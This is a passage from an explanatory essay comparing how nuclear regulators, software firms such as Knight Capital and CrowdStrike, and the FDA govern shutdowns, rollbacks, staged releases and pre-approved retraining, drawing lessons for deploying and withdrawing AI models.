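|---|---|
| Trip the reactor within 30 seconds | No appreciable heating |
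| Trip it within about 1 to 1¼ minutes | Pressure stays near normal, no damage |
| Trip it within about 1½ minutes | Pressure stays below about 3,200 psi, and emergency cooling should still work |
| Fail to trip it, but shut off the turbine at 30 seconds | Pressure peaks at about 2,700 psi, little or no fuel damage |
| Do neither | Pressure peaks at about 3,650 psi, which could deform valves needed for emergency cooling |

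Westinghouse, which designed the reactor, calculated a lower worst-case peak of 3,200 psi for Salem itself. If the control room switches had also failed, someone would have had to go two floors down and open the breakers there, which the NRC thought would take about a minute. The fast loop at Salem had a deadline of roughly 90 seconds, which everyone involved could know in advance.

### What the NRC required before the second restart

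This time the NRC's commissioners made the final decision on restarting, and the NRC's staff listed the repairs, tests and procedure changes that the company had to complete first. The manufacturer tested each new undervoltage attachment 25 times, and the company tested it ten more times once it was on a breaker. The earlier restart had taken one day to approve, but more than a month after it, at the end of March, Unit 1 was still shut.

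By June the commissioners had allowed the restart and proposed a fine of $850,000, but one of them, Victor Gilinsky, did not share his colleagues' confidence that anyone had found and resolved the underlying causes. He objected that the documents supporting the restart omitted some of the most important violations, which appeared only in the later enforcement papers. If their staff's summary left out the facts that mattered, the commissioners could have had the same trouble as Salem's manager.

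The NRC also began requiring operators to trip the reactor by hand as soon as the panels showed a valid demand for an automatic trip, without first evaluating the state of the plant. NRC staff accepted that acting on the main alarm panel alone might cause some unnecessary shutdowns, but they expected these to be rare.

### The rule on restarting

In July 1983 the NRC applied the lessons of Salem to every American power reactor. *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), known as Generic Letter 83-28, covers review after a trip, classification of equipment, testing after maintenance, and the reliability of the trip system. (ATWS means "anticipated transient without scram", a disturbance in which the automatic trip fails.) The causes of an unscheduled shutdown and the response of the safety equipment must be "fully understood" before restart. Salem's staff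 had looked into the causes on 22 February but had missed the response of the breakers.

The letter's enclosure asked each company to describe its own programme, including the criteria for a safe restart, the people responsible for the review and their qualifications, and the records they would use. The letter doesn't name one official who must sign. Reviewers had to compare what happened with how the plant should have behaved. Companies also had to say how they would preserve physical evidence and when they would call for an independent assessment, for instance by the plant's review committee if nobody could identify the cause.

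A company could therefore still restart after an ordinary trip without the NRC's permission. A mistake like the one at Salem could happen again, since the managers there believed they understood the event. The main protection is that reviewers now have to make specific comparisons, and the results can contradict a confident manager. The NRC gave companies 120 days to report under oath how far they complied, and let them contest individual requirements on safety grounds.

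The operators at Salem needed seconds to stop the reactor, but the regulator took some fifteen years to settle a general rule on permanent changes to the equipment. Regulators had first raised the possibility of a failed trip in the late 1960s. Manufacturers and power companies objected that the proposed remedies cost too much for such an unlikely event, and the two sides exchanged studies for over a decade. A new draft rule was about 95% complete when Salem's breakers failed, and the NRC adopted a rule in June 1984. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* criticises the rule as too late, because other measures had already reduced the hazard.

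### Breaking the licence in an emergency

A trip is an action that operators take within their licence. But an emergency may call for something that the licence forbids, such as switching off equipment that it says must stay on. Paragraph (x) of section 50.54 in Title 10 of the federal regulations allows a plant to depart from its licence if three conditions hold:

- there is an emergency;
- the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety;
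- no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.

Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand. Someone in the control room can give that approval without first getting the NRC's permission, but the power is narrow. A senior operator can't use it to avoid an expensive shutdown or to restart a reactor because customers need electricity. The plant must also notify the NRC promptly, so the regulator can review the decision afterwards.

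The words "at least" caused some confusion, so the NRC proposed a clarification in 2008. According to its *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available, and they need neither an operator's licence nor the agreement of anyone who has one. Some plants already had a stricter rule, under which the emergency director decides and a senior operator must approve, and the NRC let them keep it. The stricter rule seems better to methodical critics of hierarchy because it guarantees that someone with a licence has looked at the action, though it could cause delay if the two disagree.

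### Davis-Besse: when the regulator holds the right to restore

The NRC sometimes takes part in the restart decision. After certain earthquake shutdowns, Section 50.54 requires the company to show the NRC, before restarting, that the plant has suffered no damage that matters to safety. In other cases the agency steps in because it has lost confidence in the company.

That happened at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio run by FirstEnergy. In March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the pressurised water. On 13 March the NRC issued a confirmatory action letter, which records what a company has agreed to do, and the plant could not restart without the agency's approval. A special oversight panel then monitored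 the repairs and the company's management. FirstEnergy replaced the damaged lid with one from an unfinished plant in Michigan, but the panel also wanted evidence that staff would report problems and that managers would act on them. The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004 and ordered yearly independent assessments for five years.

The NRC had been far less strict about stopping the plant. In August 2001 it had asked for inspections of the nozzles in reactor lids, to be finished by the end of the year at the plants most likely to have cracks. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its planned refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, then accepted a compromise that let the plant run until 16 February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision, and that the NRC had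 come close to demanding proof of danger before acting. The NRC's chairman disputed the findings.

No operator could have made up for this by tripping the reactor, because no alarm in the control room measured the thickness of the lid. An operator's right to stop a system protects people only against faults the operator can see. For slower, less visible faults, somebody else has to be willing to order a shutdown on incomplete evidence, even though the company that pays for it will object.

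### Perrow's dilemma

Charles Perrow set out his argument about central control and local discretion in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a system with *complex interactions*, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't readily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few substitutes if something fails.

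Each property calls for a different kind of authority. When failures interact unexpectedly, no manual covers the situation, so the people closest to it need the freedom to investigate and improvise. When events move fast and leave little room for error, people have to carry out a planned response at once, which requires central control and obedience. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so central control suits it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can leave most decisions to its departments. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow concluded that it needs centralisation and decentralisation at the same time, which is impossible, and that serious accidents are therefore inevitable. He thought society should abandon nuclear power.

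His main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Operators cut back the emergency cooling water because their training and a misleading instrument reading led them to think the system held too much water. They followed a sensible rule in a situation that the people who wrote it had not foreseen.

A milder version of the problem arose at Salem. The emergency procedure told operators to shut off the turbine when a trip failed. At least one operator reasonably questioned shutting it off before confirming that the reactor had stopped, because the turbine helps carry heat away. But the NRC calculated that shutting off the turbine early would lower the peak pressure by about 950 psi in the worst case. An operator had no time to work that out, so the decision had to be made centrally and in advance. The NRC told the company to review the step, explain it to the operators and train them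 to follow the procedure.

American rules deal with part of Perrow's dilemma by assigning different decisions to different people. Tripping a reactor takes little local knowledge, so a fixed rule and one operator are enough. Restarting it takes a great deal of knowledge but is rarely urgent, so a group can take its time. The dilemma remains for decisions that are urgent and also require a great deal of knowledge, such as how to keep a damaged core cool for the next few hours. Section 50.54(x) allows staff to improvise in such cases but does not ensure that they will do it well.

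### The reply from high-reliability organisations

A group of researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few serious accidents, including air traffic control centres, an electricity company and two US Navy aircraft carriers. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini set out the results in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). They found that the same people worked under different patterns of authority at different times:

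- In routine work, they followed ranks and standard procedures.
- When the tempo rose, as when a carrier launched and recovered many aircraft, authority moved to the people with the relevant skill and information, whatever their rank.
- In a recognised emergency, they switched to roles that they had rehearsed in advance.

If authority can move like this, an organisation needn't choose permanently between central control and local discretion. An earlier paper from the group, by Gene Rochlin, La Porte and Karlene Roberts (1987), reports that even the most junior sailor on a flight deck could suspend operations immediately, and had a duty to do so if something was wrong.

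Under the NRC's reading of its emergency rule, however, the decision moves up to a senior executive when one reaches the plant, and that person may know less about the controls than the operator. This keeps responsibility clear, but La Porte and Consolini's findings suggest that it may take the decision away from the person with the best information.

The evidence from aircraft carriers has limits. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not show that less reliable ones lacked the same habits. Carriers also train constantly and carry many more people than routine work requires, which few companies would pay for. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory and the Berkeley group's against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses behind a good safety record, and thought that Perrow's theory explained them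 better. The Berkeley studies show that flexible authority is possible, which weakens Perrow's claim that nobody can combine central and local control, but they don't show how often it works.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

An AI developer could adopt the restart review fairly directly. Suppose engineers add a filter and rewrite a chatbot's system prompt on the same night, and the dangerous answers stop. They may credit the filter when only the new prompt stopped them, just as Salem's staff wrongly credited the automatic trip. If they later remove the prompt, the dangerous answers will return. A review that checks separately whether and when each safeguard acted would catch the mistake.

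Other parts of the reactor system depend on conditions that AI developers don't have. The NRC could calculate the 90-second deadline at Salem from the known physics of heat and pressure. Developers have no comparable theory for working out how long they have before a faulty model causes serious harm, or which measurement should trigger a shutdown. They also have no precise account of normal behaviour to compare a chatbot's answers with. Because a breaker has only one job, 35 successful openings are decent evidence that it can do it, but 35 good answers from a retrained model would be very little evidence of how it will handle the next million questions.

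Senior operators must also pass examinations on the plant they run to earn a licence, so the NRC knows the minimum they have learned when it allows one of them to approve an emergency departure. An AI developer can give an engineer on duty the same authority, but no outside body has examined her, and it is less obvious what the examination should cover.

Reactor operators have a known safe state to aim for, with the rods in, the chain reaction stopped and the fuel cooled. Withdrawing a model isn't safe in the same way, because people may depend on its answers. If someone outside the company has a copy of the weights, the developer can't shut that copy down.

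## Software releases: Knight Capital in 2012 and CrowdStrike in 2024

A reactor's owner can spend days reviewing a restart because unplanned shutdowns are rare. Software companies change their products far more often. *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter in a 2016 book by Google engineers, mentions up to 70 launches at the company in a week. Nobody could review them all as thoroughly as a reactor restart, so Google's engineers release each change to a few users first and prepare a quick way to reverse it.

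### Staged releases and feature flags

In a *staged release*, engineers first install a new version on a few machines, a stage called the *canary*, and monitor it for a set period. If all goes well, they extend it to one data centre and then to the rest. Google's release tools monitor the canary and automatically restore the old version if the new one causes problems. Nobody has to approve that rollback, because engineers agreed on the conditions for it beforehand.

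Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of requests. If engineers release it to everyone, 20% of all requests fail. If they send it only 5% of the traffic, 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of all requests fail. That could look like normal variation, so engineers have to measure the canary, the part of the service running the new version, separately from the rest. They also compare the two over the same hours, because if they compared the whole service before and after a Monday release, they might mistake the difference between weekend and weekday use for an effect of the new version.

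A *feature flag* is a switch inside a program that turns one feature on or off without a new installation. Engineers can offer a feature to 1% of users, then to 10%, and switch it off if necessary. Flags are especially useful in phone apps, where users may take weeks to install a corrected version. Google can send out a new feature switched off, turn it on later from its own servers, and turn it off again if it causes trouble.

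Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends making changes in stages, both to a program and to its configuration, the settings it reads. If a release causes problems, engineers should "roll back first and diagnose afterward". This is good advice as long as the earlier version still works under current conditions.

### The incident commander

Automatic rollback handles only faults that somebody anticipated. For other faults, Google's *Managing Incidents* recommends putting one person, the incident commander, in charge. Google adapted the role from the Incident Command System, which American emergency services use. The commander assigns the work, keeps a shared record of it, and fills any role that nobody else has taken. Only the operations team may change the system. Someone else keeps executives and customers informed, and a planner tracks temporary changes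 so the team can undo them afterwards.

The chapter illustrates the need for this with an invented outage. Mary, the engineer on duty, restores the previous release, which doesn't help. While she investigates, another engineer, Malcolm, installs what he thinks is a fix without telling her, and the last working servers fail. In a better-run version, Mary asks her colleague Sabrina to take command and continues the technical work herself. Sabrina tells the volunteers to put Mary's tasks first and report anything else they do.

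Sabrina doesn't need to outrank anyone, because her authority comes with the role and she hands it over at the end of the day. Sailors on the aircraft carriers that the Berkeley group studied similarly switched to rehearsed roles. Google's engineers also advise declaring an incident early. One team declares one if a fault needs a second team, if customers can see it, or if an hour of concentrated work hasn't solved it.

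### Error budgets

Product developers want to release new features, while the engineers responsible for reliability would often prefer to leave a working service alone. An *error budget* settles part of this dispute in advance. The company first chooses a target, such as successful answers to 99.9% of requests. The budget is whatever the target leaves over, here 0.1%. For a complete outage in a 30-day month, that allows

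0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes,

the figure in Google's *Availability Table*. A partial fault uses up the budget more slowly:

| Share of all requests that fail | Time until the monthly budget runs out |
|---|---|
| 100% | 43.2 minutes |
| 20% | 3.6 hours |
| 1% (the canary that fails 20% of its requests) | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 30 days |

These times assume steady traffic and no other errors. If background errors already use half the budget, the times are halved. The canary gives engineers days to notice a fault that would otherwise use up the month's budget in an afternoon.

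Under the *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a team whose service has overspent its error budget during the previous four weeks halts all changes, except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults, until the service meets its target again. The team may still work on new features if the outage came from, say, a company-wide network failure. Thurgood justifies halting changes by reporting that they cause roughly 70% of Google's outages. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or what the policy requires.

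In Fama and Jensen's terms, managers ratify the halt before anyone knows which release it will delay. That makes it harder for a team to argue that its feature deserves an exception. But Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing new features during a freeze, the changes pile up and a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows. A freeze also leaves the faulty version running, so engineers still have to repair it or roll it back.

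### Knight Capital: the rollback that made things worse

Knight Capital was an American trading firm that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its automatic router divided each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router went out of control. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, investigated, and the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault back nine years:

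1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled an order. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In 2012, Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code used the flag that had once activated Power Peg, and Knight meant to delete the old code.
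4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked.
5. On 1 August, the exchange's programme began and orders arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders.

In the about 45 minutes the fault lasted, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million.

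Knight had released the code in stages, but the exchange's programme didn't start until 1 August, so the router received none of the new orders during the earlier days. A staged release can reveal a fault early only if the system is already receiving the kind of request that triggers it.

Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders were still arriving with the flag set, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. The staff had restored a version that had been harmless a week earlier, when no orders used the flag. For a rollback to be safe, engineers have to know what the earlier version contains and test it on the requests it will receive now.

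Disconnecting the router would have stopped the new orders before anyone had diagnosed the fault, much as a reactor trip shuts down a reactor before operators know the cause. But Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and the SEC found that its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight's staff also had warnings. Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, one of the firm's systems sent a group of employees 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Google's engineers regard e-mail alerts as nearly useless for this reason.

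After trading opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring program didn't display the limit and couldn't stop orders. The unwanted positions eventually totaled $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second, too quickly for a person to respond. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group but had not connected one to this account.

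The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading, but it corrected that system without asking whether others could send erroneous orders. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets. Stopping the router couldn't undo trades with other investors, some of whom had received worse prices because of Knight's orders. Within a year of the disaster, Knight's parent company had merged with another trading firm.

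### CrowdStrike: the withdrawal that came too late

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. In 2024 the company issued two kinds of update. New versions of the software went first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content updates, which described new kinds of attack for the software to look for, skipped these stages. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that content updates were meant to answer new threats quickly, and stresses that they contained configuration data rather than code.

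According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the program supplied 20 input values for one type of content update, but that type was defined with 21. The mismatch was harmless as long as updates accepted any value in the last field, as they did in the company's tests and in four earlier updates. On 19 July, a new update required a specific value in that field. When the program tried to read the missing 21st value, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

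An automatic validator had approved the update because it also assumed that the program would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike's engineers trusted the validator and the success of earlier updates, but none of those updates had used the faulty part of the program. The restart review at Salem had a similar gap.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computers that connected only after that were safe, but Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) reports that 8.5 million had already been affected. Many of them crashed each time they restarted, often before they could download the corrected file. A technician then had to start the computer in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike could withdraw the update on its own, but it depended on thousands of customers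 to complete the repair, and airlines, banks and hospitals lost working time.

CrowdStrike reported that by 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows sensors online (copies of its software running on customers' machines) was about 99% of the number before the update. It said this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The count includes computers that never crashed, so 99% isn't the share of crashed machines that technicians had repaired.

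Releasing the update in stages would probably have prevented most of the harm. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have received it instead of 8.5 million. Its engineers would have had a good chance of noticing the problem, since machines crashed soon after receiving the file. The company has since begun releasing content updates in stages, waiting after each one and rolling back the update if problems appear. These delays give attackers more time before every customer has the new protection, which is why CrowdStrike had wanted content updates to be fast.

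Customers also gained some authority. They could already decide when to install new versions of the program, and now they can choose where and when to install content updates. A hospital could try an update on office computers before allowing it on machines that nurses use, although the nurses' machines would be less well protected in the meantime. The hospital also benefits if other customers install the update first. If every customer waited for the others, nobody would find the fault, so CrowdStrike still needs its own canary, a small group of machines that receives each update first.

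### Does outside approval prevent failures?

The obvious response to both cases is to require someone outside the team to approve each change. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim examined this practice in *Accelerate* (2018), using more than 23,000 survey responses from people at over 2,000 organisations. They asked whether teams needed outside approval, such as from a manager or change advisory board, for all changes or only risky ones, relied on peer review, or had no approval process.

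Respondents also estimated how long a change took to reach users, how often their team released, how quickly it restored service after a failure, and what share of its changes failed. Teams that needed outside approval for every change tended to deliver changes more slowly, release less often and take longer to recover, but outside approval had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. Requiring approval only for risky changes had no clear link with performance, while teams with peer review or no approval process tended to perform better. The researchers concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process, and recommended peer review combined with automatic tests.

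The survey is decent evidence that routine approval slows ordinary software work without an obvious benefit, but it isn't good evidence about rare disasters. The correlation could arise because approval slows teams down or because companies with slow, fragile systems introduce more approval. If companies mostly require approval for riskier changes, it might prevent some failures and still show no link with the failure rate. The figures were also respondents' own estimates, and the researchers recruited respondents through professional networks rather than at random. Finally, the failure rate counts every failed change equally, so a brief website fault counts as much as Knight's loss of $460 million.

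DORA, the research group that Forsgren, Humble and Kim founded and Google later bought, studied the question again in 2019. Teams with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers, and the researchers again found no evidence of fewer failed changes. Teams whose members clearly understood the approval process did better. DORA's 2024 and 2025 reports linked wider use of AI programming tools to less stable releases. These reports also rely on surveys, so they don't establish cause and effect.

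Google's experience suggests a compromise in which low-risk launches get a lighter review. From 2004 a small team of launch engineers reviewed new products and could withhold approval. The team found that other engineers tended to sidestep a process they considered too burdensome, so it gave low-risk launches an almost trivial checklist. By 2008, 30% of reviews used this checklist. Even so, by 2009 the difficulty of launching a small service was legendary within the company.

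The SEC's recommendation of a second check at Knight is consistent with the survey. A second technician checking all eight servers would have been a peer reviewer who saw the facts directly, unlike a manager who only read a report.

### Which practices suit AI models

AI developers can adopt incident command almost unchanged, because it concerns how people coordinate. Feature flags also suit some changes to a model. Google Cloud advertises flags that let product managers rewrite a model's system prompt in real time, without changing code. Developers could then recreate the gap in CrowdStrike's process by releasing the program in careful stages but the text that controls it immediately. A system prompt is configuration too, and developers should release changes to it in stages unless the changes are urgent.

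A flag can't separate the effects of retraining in the same way. Engineers can switch between the old and new weights, but if retraining damaged other abilities, they can't undo that damage with a flag and keep the improvement.

Staged release works for a new model, because a developer can send it a small share of conversations. The difficulty is measuring the results. A web server reports a failed request at once, whereas a chatbot delivers a dangerous answer as smoothly as a good one. Rare faults also need a large canary. If a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

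1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a fault occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a canary release covering 30,000 conversations has only a 26% chance of including an example. The developer would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance, and somebody would still have to recognise the bad answer. A short trial is also unlikely to reveal harm that builds up over months of use.

Developers can do part of this work without exposing users to the new model, by sending it copies of real requests, checking its answers and then discarding them. Google calls this *teeing*. It is less useful for long conversations, because the user's next message replies to the old model's answer.

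Error budgets suit failures that are frequent, easy to count and about equally serious, such as timeouts. They work poorly for dangerous advice. A 99.9% target allows 1,000 failures in a million requests, which may be tolerable for pages that don't load but not for answers that recommend a fatal dose. A developer could keep a budget for ordinary faults and stop a release after a single confirmed case of serious harm.

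Rollback is easier for a hosted chatbot than it was for CrowdStrike, because the model runs on computers that the developer controls. But the developer could still repeat Knight's mistake of restoring old software to a system that has since changed. An old model may have worked well until it was replaced, but it may never have used a tool that the developer added later, such as one that sends e-mails or makes payments. Before relying on a rollback, engineers should test the old weights with the current system prompt, tools and requests, and repeat the test whenever one of these changes.

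## Medical devices: approving retraining before it happens

Google and CrowdStrike decide for themselves when to change their software, but a company that sells medical devices in the United States often needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An FDA regulation requires a manufacturer to notify the agency again before it significantly changes a device's design, components, method of manufacture or intended use. The rule suits products that stay the same for years, but it is awkward for software that learns from data, because its makers expect to retrain it. If every update waits for a review, hospitals must use an older version in the meantime. If nobody reviews the updates, a program that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA examined, a concern that *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises.

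A *predetermined change control plan* is meant to avoid both problems. The manufacturer describes its future changes in advance, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. If the agency agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the FDA ratifies the retraining before the manufacturer does it.

### The legal basis

The FDA proposed these plans in 2019, and in December 2022 Congress added them to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as section 515C. Under that section, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The device must also be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't sell a poor product on the promise of improving it later.

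Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the *510(k)* route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, called the predicate. Under Section 515C, manufacturers must compare their device with the version of the predicate that the FDA originally cleared, not one changed under a plan. Otherwise, changes could build up along a chain of products, each compared only with the one before. A changed version can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

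### The three parts of a plan

The latest guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. It recommends the same three parts as the FDA's December 2024 edition, which describes them in detail:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it, and whether it will apply to every device or only to some hospitals or patients.
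- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the limits that the new version must meet.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

Under the guidance, manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. If each update could be one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could make the device five points worse without failing a test. When a new version misses its limits and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change.

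The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can break the law, and the FDA may seize the device or ask a court to stop its sale. A manufacturer can always choose not to make a planned change.

A plan can't change a device's intended use, and the FDA thinks it should rarely change the approved indications, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for. According to The FDA Group, a consultancy, a 2024 draft for medical devices in general also excluded new patient populations and changes made to address safety problems or recalls. A company may therefore need a new review before it can retrain a model to fix a safety problem, even though it may be able to improve a safe model without one.

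### An invented example: new scanners

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans of adults and alerts a radiologist when it finds some. The FDA authorised it for two makes of scanner. Other makes produce slightly different images, so the company wants to retrain the model on them. The FDA's guidance gives new makes of imaging equipment as an example of a change that may suit a plan. The company's plan works like this:

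1. The description names three more makes of scanner and allows at most two updates a year.
2. Retraining begins once the company has 3,000 scans from a new make, taken at five or more hospitals. Staff set some aside for testing and keep them from the engineers who train the model.
3. On the new make, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's sensitivity (the share of real bleeds it finds) must be at least 90%. On the old makes, sensitivity may be no more than two points below that of the original or the latest version. Similar limits apply to false alarms.
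4. The company releases the new version to four hospitals for a month, then to the rest.
5. If sensitivity over the last 200 confirmed bleeds on any make falls below 88%, the company restores the earlier version within a day.

Suppose the test set has 500 scans with bleeding from the new make, and the retrained model finds 470 of them, or 94%. The lower end of the interval is about

0.94 − 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 500) = 0.919,

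so the model passes. With only 100 such scans, the same 94% would give a lower end of about 89.3%, and the model would fail. The company therefore has a reason to collect more evidence.

But if sensitivity on the old scanners has dropped from 95% to 91%, the company can't release the new version, however well it reads the new scans. The engineers may be tempted to keep retraining and testing until a version passes. If ten inadequate versions each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The guidance calls for manufacturers who reuse test data to explain how they will avoid passing an inadequate version by chance.

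The rollback is quick once somebody orders it, but the trigger may be slow. If hospitals confirm 20 bleeds a week on the new make, collecting 200 takes ten weeks. The earlier version also isn't authorised for the new scanners, so hospitals that use them would lose the software, and their radiologists would have to find urgent cases without its alerts. The guidance asks whether manufacturers will rerun old scans through an updated model and report differences that matter to patients. That might catch some missed diagnoses, though probably too late for someone with a bleed in the brain.

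| Proposed change | Does it need a new submission to the FDA? |
|---|---|
| Retrain for one of the three named makes | No, if the new version passes every test |
| Retrain for a make that the plan doesn't name | Probably, as a significant change outside the plan |
| Lower the 90% limit to 85% | Yes in most cases, because this changes the plan itself |
| Read scans of children | Yes, because the authorisation covers adults |
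| Look for tumours as well | Yes, because this is a new intended use |

### How many devices have plans

Of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (about one in six) had plans, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. These figures don't show how many companies have since made a planned change.

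At least one device has been retrained under a plan that was in place when the FDA first authorised it. The device, Fibresolve, is a program that helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes the update. The retrained program had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to check that the new version was no worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

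### What recalls show

A recall can mean either correcting a device where it is or removing it. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Of these recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. That percentage is a share of recalls, not of devices. The study estimates that about 3.4% of the devices had a recall within a year of clearance.

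*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), at a median of 458 days after authorisation. The two studies drew on the FDA's lists of AI devices, so their samples must overlap heavily and neither independently confirms the other.

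In both studies, devices with less evidence before sale were recalled more often. In the 2026 study, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. This doesn't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls, since companies that test less may also differ in other ways. The number of recalls is also small, and 29 of the 43 recalled devices in the 2026 study combined software with hardware, so the AI model did not necessarily cause those recalls.

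Neither study settles whether retraining makes devices more dangerous. Lee and colleagues had a category for recalls caused by changes after release, but they put 180 of the 182 recalls in four other categories. They could have missed harmful updates because they relied on the causes that manufacturers gave, left out software updates that nobody had labelled as recalls, and would probably have counted a bad update that caused wrong diagnoses as a diagnostic error. Ren and colleagues found that the most common reported problem among recalled devices, affecting 12 of them, concerned how people used the device, which retraining may do little to fix.

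### Who orders a recall

Manufacturers start nearly all recalls voluntarily, often after discussion with the FDA, which has rarely had to order one. Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the AI device recalls in their study were voluntary.

Section 518(e) of the FD&C Act, the same law that covers the plans, lets the FDA order a recall. If there is a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death, the agency can order the company to stop distributing it immediately and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The company can then have a hearing within ten days, and the agency can turn the order into a recall only after that. The law lets the FDA restrict a device on fairly little evidence but requires more process before a recall.

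The FDA can permanently end a device's use by banning it under section 516. A ban normally requires a new regulation, but the agency can make a proposed ban effective immediately if the danger is direct and substantial. It can also ban one use of a device and leave the others legal.

Restoring a device to normal takes much longer than stopping it. When Lee and colleagues ended their study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall means that the correction or removal isn't finished, though the device may still be in use.

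### Too narrow, too broad, or blind to small groups

Some plans may be too narrow to be worth preparing. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes, and a plan doesn't help a company that later needs a change it didn't foresee. The IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), a document by an international group of device regulators, warns that preparing a plan can delay a product's launch. It suggests that a company could instead submit the plan later, with its first change to the product.

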